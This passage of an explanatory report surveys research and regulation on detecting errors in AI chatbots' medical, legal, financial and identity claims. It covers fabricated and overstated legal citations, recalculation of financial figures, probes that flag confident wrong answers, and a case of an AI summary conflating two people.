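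The 80% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of what models get wrong. Wu and colleagues found that their grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the task, although the prompt asked for them. The rates also describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as if it were complete, not how often patients come to harm. The questions came from doctors, so the rates for patients' own questions could be quite different.

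*IatroBench* (2026), a second benchmark, had similar results when it rated the severity of both kinds of error in six models' answers. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful recommendations, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. The evidence for newer models is weak. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark of safety in diagnosis, ranks Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra highest. GPT-5.2, which led the first version, is now ninth. That suggests progress, but an AI wrote the reference answers, and clinicians have not finished checking them.

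To detect an omission, a reviewer has to work out from the question what a complete answer would contain. NOHARM does this with 12,747 ratings by physicians for 100 cases. No hospital could repeat that for every question a patient types, but it could list what a complete answer should contain for the most common or most dangerous questions. For the rest, a second model could review the answer for gaps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this helped when the final reviewer was a strong model, and models did better reviewing another model's answer than their own, by 2.6 percentage points on average.

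Human review doesn't reliably fill the gaps either. In a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. Plans that combined all of GPT-5.4's recommendations with the physicians' own would have scored higher than either alone.

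## Legal claims

Statements of law often come with a citation, so a detector can start by checking the cited source. Suppose a chatbot tells a 58-year-old who has lost her job: "Under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employee must prove that age was the but-for cause of the dismissal. *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, 129 S. Ct. 2343, 2352 (2009)." A but-for cause is one without which the employer would not have dismissed her. According to the citation, the case begins on page 2343 of volume 129 of the *Supreme Court Reporter*, and the support for the claim is on page 2352, a page reference that lawyers call a pincite.

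Checking such a citation takes five steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives examples from court filings of the first four failures in the table. The fifth comes from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026).

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. |
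| Do the name and reference match? | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with the database number of another case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Is the quotation exact? | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power to punish misconduct, but the decision does not contain the quoted words. |
| Does the cited page support the claim? | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words. The case does not discuss this. |
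| Is the authority binding and still good law? | An answer applies the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs*. |

Ordinary software could do the first three checks if it had a complete database. The fourth requires a reader who understands the claim, and the fifth requires a record of what later courts have done.

### Citing a real case for more than it held

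The chatbot's sentence about *Gross* passes all five checks. The next table keeps the citation and changes the claim.

| Claim, with *Gross* as the authority | Result |
|---|---|
| An employee suing under the federal age-discrimination act must prove that age was the but-for cause. | Supported |
| An employee suing for discrimination must prove that it was the but-for cause. | Scope inflation: a different federal statute lets an employee establish race or sex discrimination by showing that it was a motivating factor. |
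| An employee suing under the federal act must prove that age was the only reason. | Strength inflation: a dismissal can have several but-for causes. |
| An employee suing over age discrimination under any American law must prove that age was the but-for cause. | Scope inflation: states have their own laws, and some set an easier test. |

All three overstated claims cite a real case with the right name, reference and page, and the cited page discusses but-for causes. A detector that only checks whether a claim and its source share a topic would not flag them, and an employee who believed one of them might drop a good case.

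### Trends in fabricated citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own list of court filings with a public database and found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. The number is growing each year, but it also depends on how many people draft filings with AI and how closely judges check them, so the growth alone doesn't show that models are getting worse.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Researchers gave 92 drafting requests, reconstructed from real filings, to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name belonged to a different reference. The fabrication rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

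If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lowest rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also include more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which are harder to check. The experiment ended with GPT-5.1, so it doesn't measure any change in the rate since then.

Models seldom abstain when they can't recall a case. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models without search tools legal questions based on real opinions and tested whether they could name the cases that the court had cited. The best score was 6.8 out of 100, though the scoring is harsh because a relevant case counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it. Twenty of the models named a specific authority in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers instead of abstaining. The prompt encouraged this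 by asking for a list. Instructions to express uncertainty reduced some of the confident fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate, so a detector has to look cases up instead of asking the model whether they exist.

### Finding planted errors in briefs

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson assembled 1,300 excerpts to test detectors. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case held, and 258 of them are wrong.

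GPT-5 (August 2025 version) had up to 30 steps per excerpt to search the web, search CourtListener (a free database of American court opinions) and read what it found. It caught 84.4% of the errors in the test portion, compared with 58.2% without these tools. Only 40.8% of its flags were correct, however, which pulled down its F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.408 \times 0.844}{0.408 + 0.844} = 0.550.$$

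Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had higher precision but lower recall than GPT-5 when it ran on Opus 4.8, with 76.1% precision, 62.8% recall and an F1 score of 68.8%. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would catch about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would catch about 63 and raise about 20. Someone facing sanctions for citing a single fake case might well prefer GPT-5 despite its lower F1 score. Both would have lower precision on ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in the benchmark, in which about a quarter of the citations contain one.

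The researchers also measured recall for each type of error:

| Error | How it arose | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented reference | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mismatched name | Name or reference of another real case | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misrepresented holding | Altered holding, or a model's own mistake | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |
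| Wrong page | Different page of the same opinion | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |

The scores for wrong pages are low partly because the agents lacked data. For many cases, only the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Gaps in the free database also cause false alarms. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 by other means, such as finding an opinion that cited the same case. A detector should report "not found in this database" separately from "does not exist".

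These gaps do the most harm to people without lawyers, who are the most likely to rely on AI for drafting and the least likely to have a paid subscription. Canada has less of this problem because the free database CanLII covers nearly all court decisions since 2001.

### Right case, wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave each model the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation named no page, so the models did not have to search for it. Each model then judged whether the text supported the claim. The citations came from American court opinions and briefs. Verma planted errors by substituting an unrelated case or another case from the same document, or by changing only the page number.

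The fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74–93% of the substitutes from the same document but only 37–61% of the wrong pages. In briefs, they caught 52–83% of the wrong pages.

GPT-5 missed many of the errors because the wrong page was on the right subject. One passage quoted a decision about a Trump casino as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", a phrase that appears on page 364. Verma changed the page number to 371, where the decision discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that isn't on that page. For about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 gave a similar assurance that the page "expressly states" the point.

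In 92% of the passages that contained a quotation and whose error GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were absent from the page. A text search that allowed for brackets and omissions would have caught most of these errors. It makes sense to check quotations with ordinary code and use a model only for checks that require understanding the text.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to confirm that any quoted words were on the page and that the page itself, not just the case in general, supported the claim. The table shows results for four of the models on court opinions, with the stricter prompt's results after the arrow.

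| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |

Verma's conclusion that the stricter prompt makes models more suspicious overall, not more selective, is true of some models but not all. If 50 of 1,000 citations had the wrong page, Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch 39 of them with the stricter prompt instead of 30, but it would raise 346 false alarms instead of 113, giving reviewers far more to check. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 26 instead of 18 and raise 48 false alarms instead of 39, so a slightly larger share of its flags would be correct.

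### Is a wrong page a good substitute for a misstatement of law?

A wrong page number is often a minor slip. One of Verma's planted errors moved the citation of *Gross* from page 2352 to page 2355, but the statement of law was still right, and a lawyer would have found the support three pages earlier. An overstated claim cites the right page and mostly matches it, but leaves out a limit. A detector could be good at recognizing missing support and bad at recognizing support that is narrower than the claim, or the reverse, so the 37–61% is a poor estimate of how much overstated law these models would catch.

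Some of the planted errors may not be errors, because the new page can also support the claim. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 84–88% of the time on average, but each labelled only 23 citations per dataset.

Verma acknowledges that changed pages may not resemble real mistakes and suggests that closely related cases could be even harder to detect. To explore this, he replaced some citations with a case that the cited opinion had criticised or distinguished (explained why it did not apply). With the ordinary prompt, however, every model caught a larger share of these substitutions (at least two thirds) than of the wrong pages in court opinions, although each set had fewer than 40 examples.

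The altered holdings in the benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson are closer to real overstatement. One holding said that "these rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge, and the altered version extended this to "any private policies", which is scope inflation. GPT-5's 83.2% recall on misrepresented holdings is therefore more relevant than its score on wrong pages. But more than half of the examples of this type in the full benchmark are models' attempts to recall what a case held, and a completely wrong holding may be easier to spot than one that is slightly too broad.

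### Why PARCEL's scores are higher

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports the best results, on PARCEL, a benchmark built from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Its 3,396 claims imitate the short explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". A model wrote claims that each opinion supports, then altered them to produce claims that the opinion contradicts or does not address. Seven models read the full opinion with one claim and labeled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not found". Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time, and only Llama 3.3 70B, at 81%, scored below 90%.

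Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction. On average, the models labeled 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the opinion did not address. Llama 3.3 70B labeled nearly half of the unaddressed claims as supported. A model can detect a contradiction by finding the conflicting sentence, but it has to check the whole opinion to conclude that a point isn't there. The models did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the opinion never cited, and classified only 72% of these correctly.

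They did best, at 97%, on claims that removed a condition, such as changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". This result is encouraging for detecting overstatement, but in these cases the opinion directly contradicts the claim. Real opinions often leave their limits unstated because the court is deciding only the facts before it.

Some apparent mistakes depend on which evidence a claim is checked against. One claim described a conviction as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the opinion gave only the section number of the traffic law. Most of the models accepted the claim, which describes that section accurately. The benchmark counts their acceptance as an error because those words aren't in the opinion, but a lawyer checking the claim against everything known would accept it.

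PARCEL's scores are higher than those in the other two studies largely because the task is easier:

| | *Who Checks the Citations?* | *Is this Citation on Point?* | PARCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | An excerpt and search tools | One citation with the cited page or opinion | One claim with the full opinion |
| Who wrote the sound claims | Mostly lawyers | Judges and lawyers | A language model |
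| What can go wrong besides reading | Failed searches, missing pages, the step limit | Support that continues on another page | Very little |

The results probably depend heavily on where the sound claims come from. PARCEL's come directly from the opinion's text, so their support is easy to recognise, and the models rejected only 2.2% of them on average. In Verma's test on court opinions, the models rejected between 4% and 44% of genuine citations, many of which may rely on inference or analogy. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because it extracted the real examples on which the claims were modelled. A law firm can expect accuracy near 97% only when it already has the right opinion and the claim closely follows the text. None of the three studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

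### Binding and current law

All three benchmarks leave out the last check, which depends on the country because countries differ in which decisions bind later courts. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), some countries treat appeal rulings as precedent, while in others only certain kinds of rulings are binding, such as those of a constitutional court. A detector therefore needs separate rules for each legal system.

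Checking a citation's case, page and holding can miss that the judgment no longer stands. One citation in the benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson comes from a brief that cited *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* on whether parole commissioners count as people who can be sued under a civil rights law. The brief noted that the court had later vacated (cancelled) the judgment on other grounds. If a chatbot left out that note, its citation would still pass all three checks.

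Lawyers look up such changes in a citator, a database that records how later decisions have treated each case. CourtListener doesn't have this information, and asking a model to read the later opinion is a risky substitute. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025), five models read US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled an earlier case. When asked whether the opinion had overruled that case, GPT-5 correctly said yes 75.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.4%. GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" in 55 of 236 cases. Gemini's errors were mostly answers of "unknown", which a reviewer would at least know to check. These models are more than a year old, but anyone using a newer one for this purpose should test it against a citator first.

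The newest version of a statute does not always apply. A dispute that reaches court in 2023 over a guarantee signed in 2016 may fall under the law of 2016. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases decided after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. The models had to choose the relevant provisions and the right version of each. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the older laws.

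The models scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about when the new code applies, but they did not apply these rules to the cases. Hints about this issue raised GPT-5.4's score on the older cases from 24% to 42% at high reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from under 15% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved too, but only to between 10% and 15%. A detector that checks every claim against current law would miss most of these errors, so detectors have to extract the date of the events and check which law governed them.

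### Advice without citations

Chatbots also give legal advice without citing anything. The detector then has to find the law itself and work out which facts the answer depends on. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The limit is ordinarily 30 days but is 60 when a federal agency is a party, so the answer "Yes, you have 30 days" would state a real rule that doesn't apply to this person.

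In another example, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how long they have to file a claim. The deadline depends on the place, the lease, the date of notice and the type of court or tribunal, so no single number is right in every case. An answer that gives one without stating these conditions is overstated, even if it happens to be correct where the tenant lives.

People without legal training often leave out important facts when they describe a case. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about a real Chinese case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. Models may fill such gaps with unstated assumptions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues in which models did this 41.1% of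 the time, although the prompts were not specifically legal.

How often models invent law depends on the place, even when the user names it. *Place Matters* (2025) used everyday problems from Reddit to compare models' summaries of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and found that the rate of invented law differed significantly between the cities. Models invented less when their repeated answers agreed more, so sampling several answers can help reviewers decide which uncited claims to check first.

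A second model can detect missing facts by listing what the question would need to contain to be answerable. *Thomson* (2026) includes a test of this skill. In one item, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the model should identify the state and the goat's owner as missing facts. The scoring penalises a missed gap more than an unnecessary question. That suits legal advice because an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds, whereas a client can lose the case over a wrong deadline.

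The detector can then compare the list with the answer. If a fact is missing, the chatbot should ask for it or explain how the result depends on it. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that refusing to help is also a failure when part of the answer is available. The tenant's chatbot can explain how to request repairs before the tenant says where they live, and the veteran's chatbot can give both deadlines and say which one applies.

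Taranukhin and Shwartz also suggest changing one legally important fact and labelling the answer again. A reviewer could ask the chatbot the appeal question twice, once with a federal agency as the opponent and once with a private company. If the chatbot answers 30 days both times, it has ignored the fact that determines the deadline. The law must actually differ between the two versions, so someone with legal training has to write them. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their scoring only on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so how often deployed chatbots fail such tests is still unknown.

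## Financial claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to invest in a company, and it answers, "Revenue was \$52.3 billion in 2023, up 6.5% on the year before, and it will keep growing at that rate. If you hold the shares in an ISA, you'll pay no tax on any gain. You should buy." (An ISA is a British tax-free savings account.) This answer contains five kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

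| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | Revenue was \$52.3 billion in 2023. | The same figure in the company's filing, for the same period and in the same unit |
| Calculated figure | Revenue grew 6.5%. | The revenue for both years and the right formula |
| Forecast | Revenue will keep growing at that rate. | Nothing can establish "will". A named forecast, with its date and assumptions, would support "analysts expect". |
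| Statement about a rule | Gains in an ISA are free of tax. | The current rule, including who can open an ISA and how much they can pay in |
| Personal recommendation | You should buy. | The price and prospects of the shares, the alternatives and the reader's circumstances |

Companies sometimes restate their results, so two genuine filings can give different revenue for the same year. A claim about that revenue has to make clear which filing it uses. Statements about financial rules need the same checks of place and date as other legal claims.

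"You should buy" would not follow even if every figure in the answer were right. The figures describe a past year, and other investors have read the same filing. If they had expected revenue to grow 10%, the price may well have fallen on news of 6.5%. The purchase could also suit someone saving for retirement but be reckless for someone who needs the money for rent in March.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker who recommends a share to an ordinary investor to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the investor's best interest, given their finances, goals and tolerance for risk. A chatbot that hasn't asked about any of these has no such basis for recommending a share, regardless of what the company's filings contain.

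People still act on chatbots' financial advice. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than \$100 by following it. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that is not a neutral party.

### Recomputing a growth rate

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a system that checks AI answers about company filings. One of their examples uses these figures, in billions of dollars:

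| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Operating income | 10.8 | 12.1 |

To check "revenue grew 6.5%", a program recognises the formula for growth, fetches the two revenue figures and does the calculation again:

$$\text{growth} = \frac{52.3 - 49.1}{49.1} = \frac{3.2}{49.1} \approx 6.5\%.$$

The same table can settle other claims:

| Claim | Recalculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
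| Revenue grew 6.1%. | 3.2 ÷ 49.1 = 6.5% | Wrong: this divides the increase by revenue in 2023 instead of 2022. |
| Operating income grew 12%. | 1.3 ÷ 10.8 = 12.0% | Right |
| Operating margin improved by 3.2 percentage points. | 23.1% − 22.0% = 1.1 points | Wrong |
| Revenue is growing 6.5% a year. | 3.2 ÷ 49.1 = 6.5% | The arithmetic is right, but one interval does not establish a trend. |

Operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue. The claim of 3.2 points comes from the paper, and the mistake may have arisen because revenue rose by $3.2 billion. The last claim would pass an arithmetic check, so a detector also has to examine the wording around a number.

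Rounding complicates the check. FinGround's rewrite of the margin claim gave an improvement of 1.2 points. Guo and colleagues count this as an error because the table gives 1.1, but the table rounds to the nearest \$0.1 billion, and the unrounded accounts could give anything from 0.9 to 1.4 points. The same rounding puts revenue growth between 6.3% and 6.7%, so an answer of "6.52%" would be more precise than the table allows, even though the division is correct. FinGround accepts calculated values within 0.5% of its own, but a better rule would account for the precision of the inputs.

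### FinGround's six claim types

FinGround splits an answer into claims, sorts them into six types and checks each type differently. It then labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For calculations such as margins, it uses a library of 47 formulas and takes the inputs from table cells. Guo and colleagues trained the detector, a version of Llama 3 8B, on labels from GPT-4o (May 2024 version).

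FinGround was tested on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which three financial experts had labelled the individual claims. The last two columns give F1 scores for FinGround and for SelfCheckGPT, which checks for disagreement among repeated answers to the same question.

| Type | Example | Check | FinGround | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was \$42.3 billion" | Match the value to a table cell | 88.1% | 68.2% |
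| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Compare the periods | 92.3% | 74.1% |
| Entity-attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the person to the role | 95.6% | 79.5% |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Recalculate the change | 89.7% | 70.8% |
| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Look the rule up in a database | 91.8% | 71.6% |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Find the formula and recalculate | 90.2% | 71.3% |

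Overall, FinGround had a precision of 92.7%, a recall of 90.2% and an F1 score of 91.4%. It did slightly worse on answers from models outside its training data, with an F1 score of 88.0% for Llama 3 70B and 87.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which are now old.

In Guo and colleagues' breakdown by claim type, FinGround leads SelfCheckGPT by 16 to 20 points for every type, with the largest lead for regulatory claims. This doesn't support their statement that computational claims benefit most from the method. Better evidence for separating the types is that when the system ran without them, the share of hallucinated claims left in its final answers rose from 3.6% to 7.2% on one set of questions and from 4.9% to 11.7% on another.

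In a separate test on 200 calculated claims, FinGround caught every error, while a general-purpose checker caught 57%. But 24 analysts at one financial firm who used FinGround in their work for four weeks reported 27 errors that it had missed. About 15 of these were calculations whose inputs the search had failed to retrieve. FinGround's recall was also lower, at 71.4%, on 50 claims where the wrong value was within 5% of the right one. Guo and colleagues advise having a person check every number when a small error would matter.

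FinGround tends to flag the careful wording that a detector of overstatement should favour. Hedged language, such as "approximately" or "may", caused 52% of its false alarms. None of its six claim types covers forecasts or personal recommendations, so a bank that adopted the system would have to add both. For every recommendation, the bank could then check what the chatbot knew about the customer. FinGround's check on rules looks only for invented references, so it could miss an answer that cites a real rule but overstates what the rule requires.

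### Errors introduced by rewriting

FinGround also rewrites claims that fail its checks and cites the source paragraph or table cell. Of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful to the evidence and 4.1% contained a new error. The risk was higher for answers with three or more rewritten claims, 14.3% of which contained at least one new error, although that estimate comes from only about 30 answers.

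Rewriting calculations without treating them as a separate type worked much worse, introducing new errors in 34% of them. RARR, the general method Guo and colleagues tried, assumes that one source contains the answer, but a growth rate needs two figures and a formula, and often no passage states the result. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of separate handling by an unknown amount, because the 34% covers only calculations whereas the 4.1% covers all types. For high-stakes uses, FinGround can delete a failed claim instead of rewriting it.

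### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Recalculation works only if the program finds the right figures. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether probes on a model's activations could flag wrong calculations without a separate search. The study used three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It drew about 6,100 usable questions from FinQA, which covers S&P 500 companies' filings from 1999 to 2019, and 1,138 shorter questions from TAT-QA, which covers tables in annual reports.

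Each model received an excerpt from a filing and reasoned step by step to a numerical answer. An answer counted as right if it was within 2% of the reference, allowing for differences of scale such as 0.065 and 6.5%. Because the excerpt contained the evidence, a wrong answer was also unsupported. Wang then sampled eight more answers to the same question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it.

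Between 15% and 23% of the unanimous answers on FinQA were wrong. Wang compared the probes with token probabilities and P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is right:

| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that were right | 69.9% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| Share of all answers that were unanimous but wrong | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| *AUROC on unanimous answers* | | | |
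| Best single output signal | 61.5% | 55.0% | 62.4% |
| Probe read before the answer | 72.7% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Probe read over the whole answer | 76.6% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| *Errors caught by reviewing 20% of all answers* | | | |
| P(True) | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Output signals combined | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Probe read over the whole answer | 45% | 38% | 44% |

Across both sets of questions, the probes had an AUROC of 68–77% on unanimous answers, compared with 55–63% for the best output signals. The advantage is well established only on FinQA. On TAT-QA, each model gave 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers, and the difference could be due to chance for two of the three models.

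The probes' scores are less impressive than they look. In a pilot on 800 questions, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. It still reached 62.5% by using surface features of the text, which makes that a fairer baseline than 50%. The probe read before the model answered also did nearly as well as the full one, so much of what both detect is probably how hard the question is.

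Probes can still improve a review. Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 questions like those in FinQA and gets 301 wrong, and reviewers can check only 200 answers. If they choose at random, they will find about 60 of the 301 errors, or 20%. If they check the answers that the probe rates most suspicious, they will find about 135, or 45%. A perfect ranking would find 200. After the review using the probe, about 166 errors would remain among the 800 unchecked answers, or about one in five.

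The probe's advantage was largest for wrong signs and for calculations in which the model had found the right inputs but used them wrongly. On unanimous errors in such calculations, its AUROC was 70–74%, compared with 50–56% for the combined output signals. A program that recalculates can also catch these errors and give the reviewer the right number. The probe is therefore most useful when the program can't find the figures or recognise the formula.

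Moving a probe trained on FinQA to TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC by 7 to 16 points, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the output signals, which need no training. This happened even though both datasets consist of arithmetic questions on company filings, so a firm can't expect a probe trained on either to work on questions about mortgages or pensions, and would need labelled examples from each task. Wang tested only numerical answers from models with at most 9 billion parameters, with their built-in reasoning modes off. The results may not hold for much stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

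### What financial regulators require

Regulators mostly apply their existing rules to firms that use AI. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes its rules as "technologically neutral" in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), so a firm is as responsible for a chatbot's statements as for an employee's. *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) explains that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on the audience. The firm then has to review and keep the output under the rules for that category.

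Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* quotes FINRA's main rule on communications, Rule 2210, as requiring them to be "fair and balanced". The rule also requires communications to give investors a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and it bans exaggerated and unwarranted claims. A true figure can therefore break the rule if a firm uses it to make an investment sound safer than it is. FINRA defines hallucination broadly, as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. It suggests that firms test their models for accuracy, store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and have people check outputs regularly, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

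In Britain, the support a financial claim needs depends on who provides the chatbot. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but a tool built to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. "You should buy" could therefore be regulated advice if it comes from a bank's tool but not if it comes from ChatGPT. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports on another 2026 survey for the FCA, in which 5,026 consumers were told about someone who had received investment advice from a general-purpose tool. Only 40% recognised that this person had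 no formal route to recourse.

The rules could change. A July 2026 review for the FCA recommended that it consider, within three to six months, whether regulation should cover general-purpose models (Scottish Financial News, *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*). In October, however, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

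For now, the FCA has asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, made the request in a speech on 19 October, covered by EconoTimes, and set no deadline. A disclaimer may correct readers' belief that they will be compensated for bad advice. But a general warning below the answer applies equally to the revenue figure and to "you should buy", so readers can't tell from it which of them lacks support.

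## Claims about who a person is

An identity claim can fail because the system has attached one person's record to another, inferred a trait such as religion from weak clues, or stated that someone did something without evidence that they did. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence, as these invented claims about a dentist called Anna Berg show:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
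|---|---|---|---|
| Who someone is | The dentist Anna Berg is the Anna Berg who went bankrupt in 2019. | A bankruptcy record that matches her on details few people share, such as a date of birth | The same name |
| A trait | Anna Berg is Lutheran. | Her own statement | Her surname, or the religion of most people in her town |
| A deed | Anna Berg overcharged her patients. | A finding by a court or regulator, or her own admission | A complaint, which supports only "a patient accused her" |

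### One person mistaken for another

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of an error in an AI Overview, a summary that Google often shows above its search results. The First Nation's leaders had read there that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, but he has none. The summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname (The Globe and Mail, *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation*, 2025). The First Nation apologised, and MacIsaac says that Google did too (Lethbridge Herald, 2025).

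A support judge could easily pass such a summary, because the articles about the other man were real and were about someone named MacIsaac. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation, in which true facts about different people or companies combine into a false answer. A shared surname is weak evidence that a source and a claim are about the same person.

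Suppose 60 men in a region share a surname, and an article about a conviction gives only that surname. Without other information, the chance that it concerns any particular one of them is 1 in 60. If the article adds an age and a town that fit three of them, the chance for each of those three rises to 1 in 3, which is still far too low to support the claim "he was convicted". A single firm conflict, such as the wrong age, rules a man out. Famous people may be at particular risk of being misidentified, since most search results for their surname will be about them.

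### Why a group's tendency does not establish a trait

Suppose 2% of adults have a certain illness, and members of an online forum about tiredness are five times as likely to have it. Despite this strong tendency, only 10% of the forum's members have the illness, so a chatbot that told each of them "you have this illness" would be wrong 90% of the time.

When a trait is common in a group, a guess that a member has it will usually be right, but the evidence is still about the group. If 85% of a country's nurses are women, that supports "most nurses are women" and perhaps "this nurse is probably a woman", but not "this nurse is a woman". The same nurse also belongs to groups defined by age, town and hobbies, each with a different percentage, and the statistics don't settle which one to use. A system that called every nurse a woman because of the 85% figure would also be wrong about every male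 nurse, so its errors would always fall on the same people.

Even good evidence of a trait, such as the person's own statement or a medical record, can go out of date, because people recover from illnesses and leave religions.

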